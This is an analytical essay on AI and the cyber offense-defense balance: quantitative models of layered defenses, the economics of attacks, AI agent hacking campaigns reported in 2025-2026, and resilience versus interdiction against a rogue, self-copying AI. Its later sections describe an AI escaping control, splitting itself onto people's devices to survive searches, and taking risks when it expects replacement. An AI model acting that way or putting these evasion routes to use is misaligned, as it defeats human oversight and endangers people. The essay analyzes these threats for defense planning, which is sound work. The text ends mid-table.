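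The defender's hope is to catch the attacker first. If each attempt goes undetected with probability *u*, Lohn estimates the chance that at least one of *M* attackers succeeds as

*L* = 1 − (1 − *u*^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*))^*M*.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5 percent of attempts. An attacker must therefore make an average of 285 failed attempts without being detected, and the formula gives a 4.4 percent chance of a breach. Doubling the number of layers, the average attempts per layer or the detection rate would cut that chance to about one in 50 million or less. Doubling the number of attackers would raise it only to 8.6 percent.

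However, the formula is too favorable to the defender because it uses the average number of failures for every attacker. Some of the 100,000 attackers will fail less often, and they are the most likely to get through. At any layer, an attempt breaks through 5 percent of the time, and it fails and alerts the defender 4.75 percent of the time. An attacker therefore has a 51 percent chance of breaking the layer before being caught. The chance of breaking all 15 layers is about one in 22,000, so four or five of the attackers should succeed. The chance of at least one breach is 99 percent, or 87 percent if the defender can also detect successful attempts.

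Lohn's main conclusion holds after this correction, since each additional layer still stops about half of the remaining attackers. But the defender needs 22 layers instead of 15 to keep the chance of a breach at about 4 percent.

Lohn's model has one target. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 such targets, each facing 100,000 attackers.

| | Every attacker has average luck | Luck varies |
|---|---|---|
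| Chance of a breach at one target with 15 layers | 4.4% | 99% |
| Expected number of the 1,000 targets breached | 44 | 988 |
| Layers per target for about a 5% chance of any breach | 22 | 32 |

Under Lohn's formula, a defender needs seven more layers at each of 1,000 targets, or 7,000 more in total, to protect them all about as reliably as a single target. The number of layers needed per target grows slowly with the number of targets, but the defender has to add them at every target.

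Lohn also assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching an attacker. Without repairs, the next attacker could start where the last one stopped, if it knew what had worked. The 15 layers would then fall after about 300 attempts in total, and the defender would catch only about 14 attackers. But the model also leaves out a benefit of repairs, which is that fixing a flaw one attacker used blocks others who have found it.

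The model assumes that attackers don't share information, because they might worry that defenders would overhear them. That assumption is less plausible for many AI agents working for one operator. In the PaperCut campaign, files that the security firm Blackpoint Cyber recovered showed the operator analyzing failures, changing the code and retrying in waves (*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*). Lessons from one target could therefore improve attacks on the next.

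Catching an attacker can also end the whole campaign, rather than just reset the defenses. Lohn's earlier paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), points out that making more attempts increases the chance of discovery, which can help defenders trace attacks to their source and disrupt them. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of leading the defender to the operator and ending the campaign. The attacker then has at most about a 9 percent chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts it plans. If the defender could only block each attempt, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed.

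### When both sides invest more

Lohn models how much defense it takes to offset a given number of attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models is about zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. With efforts *A* and *D*, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, up to the limit of *N*. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero days is

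min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*.

The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws as both sides increase their efforts equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero days. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already fixed a growing share of what the attacker finds.

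The turning point can come long before the software is safe. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the number of zero days peaks at 250, when each side finds 500. It is still 90 when each finds 900, and it drops below one only when each finds 999. If one zero day is enough for a serious breach, the defender may have to find nearly every flaw.

The model assumes that both sides search independently, that effort has constant returns and that nobody introduces new flaws during the period. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern holds even with diminishing returns. The defender benefits if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if both use similar automated tools. The short-term effect of better tools is therefore unclear even in this simple model.

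Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in a thinly held front, but more troops on both sides eventually let the defender cover all of it. They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- full coverage of any one point of attack stops almost every attack there;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point;
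- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at any point.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in each other's way. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the ship fires ten interceptors, one at each missile. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target and half the missiles that get through hit the ship, the ship should expect one hit. If each side fires 100, it should expect ten. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones could eventually give a defender full coverage against other drones, but they consider this far from certain.

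In Lohn's first model, increasing the number of layers and attempts together can also raise the chance of a breach before lowering it. If each layer fails 90 percent of the time and the attacker makes one attempt per layer, the chance of a breach rises from 90 percent with one layer to 99 percent with ten, then falls to 23 percent with 50. If each layer fails only 43 percent of the time, the chance falls from the start.

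*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more, so it is hard to tell where AI has put the two sides on such a curve. It notes that defenders of critical systems need reliable tools but lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, a constraint attackers don't face.

### When new flaws keep appearing

Defenders may never reach full coverage if developers keep adding flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a steady arrival of new flaws that defenders must discover and then patch. Attackers who know about a flaw attract others to it, and each attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves.

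The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows at a lower rate than both the rate at which defenders discover a flaw and their spare patching capacity. Spare capacity is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. If either defensive rate is too low, a few flaws stay open so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average is infinite.

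Equal improvements on both sides can leave the defender much worse off. In one example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. AI then doubles the discovery rate, the patching rate and the rate at which attackers arrive. The attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55 because the rate at which they leave hasn't changed. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, which is below the attackers' growth rate, so the average becomes unlimited.

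This result depends on which rates AI changes. If AI also doubled the speed at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves, the attackers' growth rate would be 0.30, and the average would fall to about 7 exploits per flaw. The average is also unlimited only if interest in a flaw keeps growing for as long as the flaw stays open. In a second version of the model, where each attacker attracts fewer newcomers as time passes, the average stays finite.

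Cosandal and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed total of discovery and patching capacity. In both versions, the defender should make the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. A defender who can patch quickly but discovers flaws slowly should therefore move resources to discovery.

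## What AI has changed in the costs of attack and defense

To apply these models to AI, a defender needs to know how many targets an attacker can strike, what each attempt costs and how often it succeeds. Since 2025, AI companies, security firms and journalists have published some figures for each, almost all from attacks on computers.

### When an attack pays

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the choice facing an attacker who wants money with a simple equation:

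value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparation.

Preparation means finding a flaw in software and working out how to exploit it. Popular software is harder to break into, but a program with a thousand times as many users doesn't cost a thousand times as much to attack, so criminals have mostly concentrated on popular programs. For example, if each victim brings in $2, an attacker who spends $10,000 on preparation needs 5,000 victims to break even, while one who spends $100 needs 50.

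Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can change two terms of the equation in the attacker's favor. They reduce the cost of preparation, and they can raise the profit per victim because a model can search each victim's files for whatever that person would pay most to protect. Criminals usually make the same demand of everyone because searching by hand would take too long to be worthwhile for any but the richest victims.

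The paper tests the second idea on half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A standard scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, and just under 70 percent of its results were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95 percent correct, but cost $60 to $100. But prices were falling fast. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much.

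### Why attackers ignored most weak targets

Most internet users take few precautions, yet most come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the economics of attacking many people at once. An attacker who sends the same attack to millions of users earns the average return, which depends on the whole population's efforts, as under summation, rather than on the most careless user's. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

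Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, such as mass emails, from attacks that require separate work on each victim. Doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost of a scalable attack but doubles the cost of the second kind, so attackers who use the second kind have to choose targets carefully. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that these attackers need unusually valuable victims and a way to identify them.

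Profitable targets are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose a proportion *d* of targets would be profitable to attack, and the attacker breaks even if a proportion *T* of attacks pays off. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about *T*/*d* times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 has to pay off, the sign must be about 500 times as common. By comparison, Herley's figures imply that a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it.

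Turning access into money is another obstacle. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need intermediaries to pass the money on, and each intermediary is useful only once or twice. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 for control of a thousand infected computers, or less than 20 cents each.

### Cheaper attacks on small targets

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether AI could make obscure software worth attacking. They used an LLM to search the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged possible flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or about $14 per real flaw and $90 per serious one, excluding the researchers' time.

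In May 2025 they judged that attacking these extensions would not yet be profitable. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of a similar type of flaw, so a flaw in a little-used extension would be worth very little to a criminal. The model also couldn't produce and test working attacks without help. They noted that both limits depended on the models of that time.

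Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply the same reasoning to what they call trailing-edge organizations, which have old software and few security staff and are slow to install security updates. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey which found that 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. The survey may exaggerate the problem a little, since a small firm can have automatic updates without a written policy.

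Neglecting security could make financial sense while vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by letting attackers automate more of their work, enabling less skilled people to attack, and making it harder for investigators to identify culprits from their habits and tools.

This also limits how well models of rising investment on both sides apply to such companies. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, the defender eventually benefits if both sides keep investing, but a company that doesn't respond to the attacker's investment never reaches that point.

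A rival explanation for the shortage of attacks is that criminals hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint can last, because coordination becomes harder as the number of attackers grows and attackers can't always predict how much damage they will do. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted US fuel supplies, the alleged attackers denied intending such serious disruption.

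### Campaigns against many targets

The table shows the size of five campaigns in which AI agents did much of the work.

| Campaign | Targets | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, September 2025 | About 30 organizations | A handful of break-ins |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, reported September 2026 | About 50 organizations | Access to at least three |
| Russian-speaking thieves, reported September 2026 | About 30 AI companies in four days | Failed to reach an unreleased AI model |
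| PaperCut servers, reported September 2026 | Total unknown | Break-ins at 395 organizations |
| Online stores, from September 25, 2026 | More than 1,200 sites | Break-ins at about 100 companies |

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attackers who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work or supposed secrets that were already public, so the attackers had to check them.

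Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which a break-in at one software provider exposed data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. The break-in resembles the problem of interdependent security, because the customers' own precautions couldn't prevent a loss that began at their supplier. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

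The best cost figures come from the attacks on online stores. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker spent about $5,000 on AI services. That comes to about $4 for each site attacked and $50 for each company breached. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) says the hacker "did almost none of the work".

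About one attempt in twelve succeeded. This rate isn't directly comparable with the handful of successes among 30 targets a year earlier, because those targets included large technology companies and government agencies.

Other recent cases also involve few people and many victims. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal with a team of agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes one operator who used 12 agents against organizations in 11 countries. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how they coordinate AI systems rather than for their technical skill.

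### Whether small targets are still safe

Herley's condition still applies, but the numbers in it have changed. Suppose a profitable victim yields $1,000. If each attack costs $50, one in 20 has to pay off, as in Herley's example. At $4 each, one in 250 is enough. If one target in 10,000 is profitable, the attacker then needs a sign that is 40 times as common among profitable targets as among all targets, instead of 500 times. At 10 cents each, the attacker could attack everyone without needing a sign.

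Attackers can also pay almost nothing for AI services by using stolen access keys, which leaves other people with the bill. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, a political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

It is less clear that making money from attacks has become easier. Reuters, which first reported the attacks on online stores, could not determine whether they led to data theft, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reports that two of the victims, Deere and SharkNinja, said they had no sign of intruders reaching sensitive data. But another hacker using the same attack software stole credit card details. In a separate attack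 on the AI coding service OpenCode in October 2026, intruders got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some cases, according to Forlini.

Florêncio and Herley's explanation therefore only partly holds. Attackers who want money still need to earn more than they spend, and a break-in at a small site may be worth less than $50. But being small no longer protects a site from attack, since an attacker can now afford to try more than a thousand online stores and see which ones are profitable. Spies and political activists never needed to make a profit, and cheaper attacks let them reach more targets too.

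### Finding, fixing and installing

AI has also made it much cheaper for defenders to find flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but that is about 1,400 out of 100,000, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700.

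Large companies can fix many security flaws at once. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models for the volume.

Elsewhere, fixing flaws has fallen behind finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix. Some of the others may have been reported too recently to fix, or fixed without an update to the ledger. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues reported all 19 flaws in browser extensions, and only one developer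 replied and repaired the extension.

AI can help write a fix, but someone still has to check that it works and doesn't break anything else. A volunteer who maintains a small program may not have time for hundreds of bug reports. Since one good fix can serve every user, a few paid programmers could do a lot to reduce this backlog.

Defenders can be slow to install fixes. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. In the same year, intruders stole records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting agency. Murphy and Stone explain that Equifax had begun installing the fix within days of the warning but missed one old web application.

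Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, so delays in installing the fix become more dangerous when AI helps attackers exploit the flaw sooner. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 estimate that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks. If attackers learned of a flaw on the day the fix came out, and AI cut those three weeks to one day, defenders would have about a day to install the fix before an attack was ready.

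| Time taken to install the fix | Days exposed if an attack takes 21 days to prepare | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 60 days | 39 | 59 |
| 150 days | 129 | 149 |

The slowest organizations remain the most exposed, but those that install fixes within two weeks are no longer completely protected. Murphy and Stone therefore think it won't be enough for slow organizations to catch up with today's best defenders.

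The slowest step therefore differs between organizations. For software with few maintainers, it is writing fixes, while for a company running old systems, it is installing them. Finding flaws is now rarely the main constraint. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, a defender should match its discovery rate to its spare repair capacity, so these figures suggest that many defenders should spend any additional money on repairs.

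Restrictions meant for attackers can also delay defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company first turned to a closed model for help, but the model's safety rules blocked the request. Forlini reports that the company then used an open model from China to fend off the attack.

### What still limits attackers

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine arguments for an advantage on each side.

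| Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
|---|---|
| They shape the digital terrain | They need only one success |
| They can make systems resilient | They choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can add local resources | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense has to be reliable |
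| Attacks take time | Defense involves more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defense has systematic weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defense has systemic weaknesses |

In the last two rows on the attackers' side, a "systematic" weakness is usually one that recurs in many places, and a "systemic" weakness is one that can bring down connected systems.

The recent campaigns are relevant to several of these arguments. Defenders still outnumber human attackers, but that matters less when one person can run many agents. Attackers also need less reliability than defenders. Carlini and colleagues note that if a tenth of an attacker's attempts fail because the AI reported a nonexistent flaw, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. A defender who installs a faulty fix, however, can shut down a working system.

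Lohn concludes that the question has no single answer. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, says in a summary that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because defenders can delay an intruder. But the AI would have to do defensive work reliably, and defenders would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Defenders also have larger and more complicated systems to protect because of AI, and the AI components can themselves be vulnerable.

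Steps that attackers haven't automated can limit them too. If people still do 10 to 20 percent of the work, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, the same team can run at most five to ten times as many operations, even if the AI's share takes no time. To run a hundred times as many, the team would have to automate 99 percent of the work.

That limit had already weakened by autumn 2026, when the operator behind the attacks on online stores did very little after starting the agents. In most of Anthropic's 2026 cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, but neither task takes much work per target if the attacker accepts a long list of similar sites.

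Attackers also need access to a capable model. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 campaign as it identified them, which is a form of interdiction. Bans work less well against attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Speed can also make attackers easier to catch. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's finding that the attackers used tools that favored speed over stealth and left plenty of evidence behind. In Lohn's model of detection, an intruder who breaks each layer in half the time but is twice as likely to be noticed at any moment gains nothing. However, the extra evidence helps only defenders who monitor for it. Equifax, for example, took 76 days to notice the intruders in 2017.

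## What hardening alone would cost against autonomous AI agents

In most of the attacks described so far, a person started the agents, so an arrest could in principle have ended the campaign. Researchers now also plan for an AI system that operates outside anyone's control and keeps copying itself to new machines. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, calls this a rogue AI. A defender could try to find and shut down the copies (interdiction), or leave them running, harden its targets and recover from the attacks that succeed (a resilience-only defense).

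Few writers recommend resilience alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as a layer that complements technical safeguards and companies' risk management, and finds current efforts uneven and largely untested. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes closer. Its plan relies on resilience and does not restrict the pace of AI progress, but Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to be able to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces.

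### Expendable copies

A terrorist cell that fails may lose its members and money. When a defender stops one copy of an AI system, another copy can take over, so the attacker loses only some computing time. The opportunity cost of another attempt is close to zero, and in Bier's model no affordable amount of hardening then deters an attack.

The system as a whole may have more to lose than a single copy does. Suppose an attempt has a 1 percent chance of a gain worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of leading investigators to every copy. If the system values its future at 50, the expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 2.5, so the attempt isn't worth making. A defender who relies only on resilience gives up this deterrent, because nobody is looking for the copies.

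The threat of removal also deters a system less when its future is short. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that an AI system expecting replacement may take large risks. If its future is worth only 5 in the example, the expected loss falls to 0.25 and the attempt is worth making. By contrast, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that an AI already in a powerful position has much to lose, so a good chance that its attack would even partly fail could deter it.

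Copies of an AI agent can also attack in parallel. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations achieve, and that AI will ease this shortage. An attacker with enough copies can attack every target, so the defender has to harden all of them.

The copies can also share what they learn. If 1,000 targets all use the same 15 layers as in Lohn's example, copies that share their discoveries fail about 285 times in total, instead of 285 times per target. Catching a copy helps the other targets only if they all install the resulting repairs.

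### Attempts that accumulate

If nobody removes the source of the attacks, a small yearly risk builds up. As an illustration, suppose an AI system makes 1,000 independent attempts a year on one target, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one breach within *t* years is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(1,000*t*).

The table compares this with three other policies.

| Policy | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
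|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardening, no interdiction | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Interdiction cuts attempts by 90% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Interdiction ends all attempts after one year on average | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Hardening halves the success probability every year | 10% | 18% | 18% |

If interdiction cuts attempts by 90 percent, the target faces the same risk over ten years as it would over one year without interdiction. Hardening that lowered the success probability to one in 100,000 would protect this target equally well. But the defender would have to buy that hardening again for every other target, while reducing the number of copies reduces attempts on every target.

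The last row shows that a resilience-only defense doesn't have to fail eventually, because the total risk levels off if hardening improves fast enough. Under the exponential formula, halving the success probability every year costs an additional 0.69 units per target each year, on top of maintaining the existing defenses. If the number of attempts doubles every year, this spending only keeps the yearly risk constant, and the chance of a breach within ten years is again 63 percent.

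How much these breaches matter depends on whether the defender can recover. With 1,000 such targets and fixed hardening, about 100 breaches would occur every year. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI incidents, including accidents and misuse, could together cancel out much of the benefit of AI even if each is far too small to be a national catastrophe. Jackson therefore sees the ability to absorb such losses as a competitive advantage for a country or company. If nobody could recover from a breach, the important number would be the chance of the first one.

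### The case that hardening alone costs too much

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or social resilience would be enough. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Byrnes argues, for four main reasons, that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect the world from dangerous ones. The models in earlier sections support each reason under certain conditions.

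One reason is that attackers have an advantage over defenders. In Clark and Konrad's model, the attacker needs to win on only one front, and the defender's expected gain falls to zero as the number of fronts grows. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, similarly observe that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense.

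Byrnes also expects defenders to run short of resources. The resources needed to harden equal targets rise in proportion to their number. In the General Lotto model of a system that fails when any one part fails, the defender's budget has to grow in proportion to the number of parts to keep the odds constant.

People may also not trust a well-behaved AGI enough to let it defend them. If they make it wait for approval while the attacker acts freely, only the attacker gets faster. In Lohn's model of detection, doubling the attacker's speed roughly doubles the number of layers the defender needs.

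Finally, Byrnes thinks the world needs to prevent dangerous AGIs from arising at all. The strongest argument for this is that an AGI that nobody removes can keep trying, so attempts accumulate. That argument is weaker if hardening improves faster than the number of attempts grows.

Byrnes's alternatives are drastic. They include forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, letting friendly AGIs act without accepting human correction, and building a massive defense system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Byrnes considers all of these unlikely, so the argument doesn't show that there is an easier way to be safe.

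*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that there is a very long list of things to protect, including weapons, food, water, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars. An attacker could disable many of these or use them against people. Governments would need public support to harden them all, and the work could take years. Hardening might also do nothing against a weapon that an AI invents later. In the models' terms, the defender may not know all the targets, or may finish hardening them too late.

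The same article gives a good reason to try hardening targets anyway. Defenses at the target work against anyone's AI, including one that a criminal has modified. A developer's safeguards protect people only from that developer's own models, and only while nobody removes them.

### Reasons to expect hardening to work

Hardening costs much less if only a few targets could lead to catastrophe. Buterin expects ordinary software to remain full of bugs because companies will keep choosing new features over security, but he doesn't expect this of systems that keep people alive.

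Suppose each target faces the attacks in the illustration, and the defender wants no more than about a 1 percent chance of any breach in ten years. Hardening 20 critical targets takes 7.6 units each, or 152 in total. Hardening 1,000 targets takes 11.5 units each, or about 11,500 in total. The lower total depends on the defender knowing which 20 targets are critical and finding any others that could give access to them.

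Gruetzemacher gives two examples of protection for critical systems that don't depend on outwitting the AI. Robots could stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renewed their permission to operate. People could also keep the ability to shut down power stations by hand, and restarting one could require two people to be present.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* proposes basing reliable safeguards on mathematical and physical limits that apply to any intelligence. One example is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message it encrypts. If the sender uses it only once and keeps it secret, no amount of computing can reveal the message. An attacker would have to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, and either attempt might fail or attract attention.

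Requiring several people to agree makes persuasion harder. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions are independent, it has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading them all. But over 1,000 independent attempts, it would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone therefore has to respond when one of the three reports an approach. Vermeer and Heitzenrater count on delays and alarms to give people time to react, and they don't promise perfect protection.

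*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that human attackers have already beaten some of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. This is a fair objection to relying only on keeping equipment offline, but it doesn't show that an attacker could defeat several different safeguards at once.

Buterin illustrates layered protection with an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, rapid testing and quarantine cut the remainder to a third, and stronger immune defenses remove a third of what was left. Together they would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would infect 0.8 on average, so outbreaks would shrink. The figures are rough guesses, and Buterin accepts that a biological attack by an AI would still be extremely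 dangerous.

One repair can also protect many targets. Suppose it costs 2.3 units per machine to cut an attack's success probability by 90 percent, or about 2,300 units to harden 1,000 machines separately. If a single software fix achieves the same reduction and costs 200 units to write and 0.05 to install on each machine, the total is 250. The fix works like shared protection, although it does not act on the attacker. It helps only machines that run the same software and receive the fix.

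Defenders can run copies of AI systems too. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a superhuman AI that kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that it gives the AI enormous new powers but leaves everybody else's defenses almost unchanged. If developers have bug-finding tools as good as the attackers', they can remove most bugs before releasing a program. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this is how defenders eventually benefit when both sides search harder.

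Such tools also partly address Byrnes's point about trust. A narrow AI tool can read code and report possible flaws without being able to change anything, and a person or another program can check each report. This requires much less trust than giving an AGI control of a network.

Buterin would combine hardening with slowing the development of superhuman AI, which would give defenders more time. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware as the least intrusive way to slow it.

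### Interdiction has many targets too

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Hunting down every copy of an AI is also a weakest-link problem, because if one surviving copy can rebuild the rest, the search has to succeed everywhere. If the searches in 190 countries each had an independent 99 percent chance of finding every copy there, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 15 percent.

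Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could survive a search by splitting itself into pieces and hiding them on people's phones and computers, along with a small program that follows the news. When governments began to restore the networks they had shut down, the program would reassemble and restart the AI, so lifting the restrictions before removing every copy would bring back the original danger. A single country could manage a widely distributed AI system only if other countries cooperated or if it violated their sovereignty.

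An incomplete search can still help if the aim is only to reduce the number of attempts, because removing each copy helps. The problem is then closer to summation than to a weakest link. However, the remaining copies may multiply. If a search removes 99 percent of the copies and the survivors double every month, the population returns to its original size in less than seven months. Repeating the search each time it recovers would cut the average number of copies by a little under 80 percent.

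Vermeer examines three ways the United States might try to stop a rogue AI worldwide at short notice:

- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions high above the ground could damage electronics, but strong coverage of the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
- **An internet shutdown.** Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the 12 are based in the United States. But an AI could use stored records or the numerical addresses themselves. Cutting physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables.
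- **Narrow AI programs.** "Digital vermin" would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and "hunter/killer" programs would delete it. Both ideas are speculative, and the programs could themselves get out of control.

In an internet shutdown, the defender becomes the attacker of a parallel system. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but an AI might need only a little of what was left. A shutdown would also contain the AI without removing it. Vermeer concludes that no existing technical option is likely to be reliable, so the most important thing is to prevent a rogue AI from spreading.

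Interdiction is also difficult when the AI belongs to a rival government. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a proposal for countries to deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening sabotage. It objects that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. Identifying the attacker may also be difficult. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants found that they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape the international response.

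Interdiction is far easier before an AI spreads. Gruetzemacher identifies a short period after a system escapes when it is still running on identifiable computers. If all the copies are in one data center, the defender has to search one place instead of 190 countries, and staff there may be able to stop the system without outside help.

### What decides between them

In the last example, the attacker again strikes every site, so each one loses 100 a year if undefended. Each unit of hardening costs 1 and has the same returns as before. An interdiction program costs 500 a year and cuts the number of attacks by 90 percent. The table gives the lowest yearly total of spending and expected losses.

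| Defense | 20 sites | 1,000 sites | 1,000 sites, hardening at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening alone | 112 | 5,605 | 791 |
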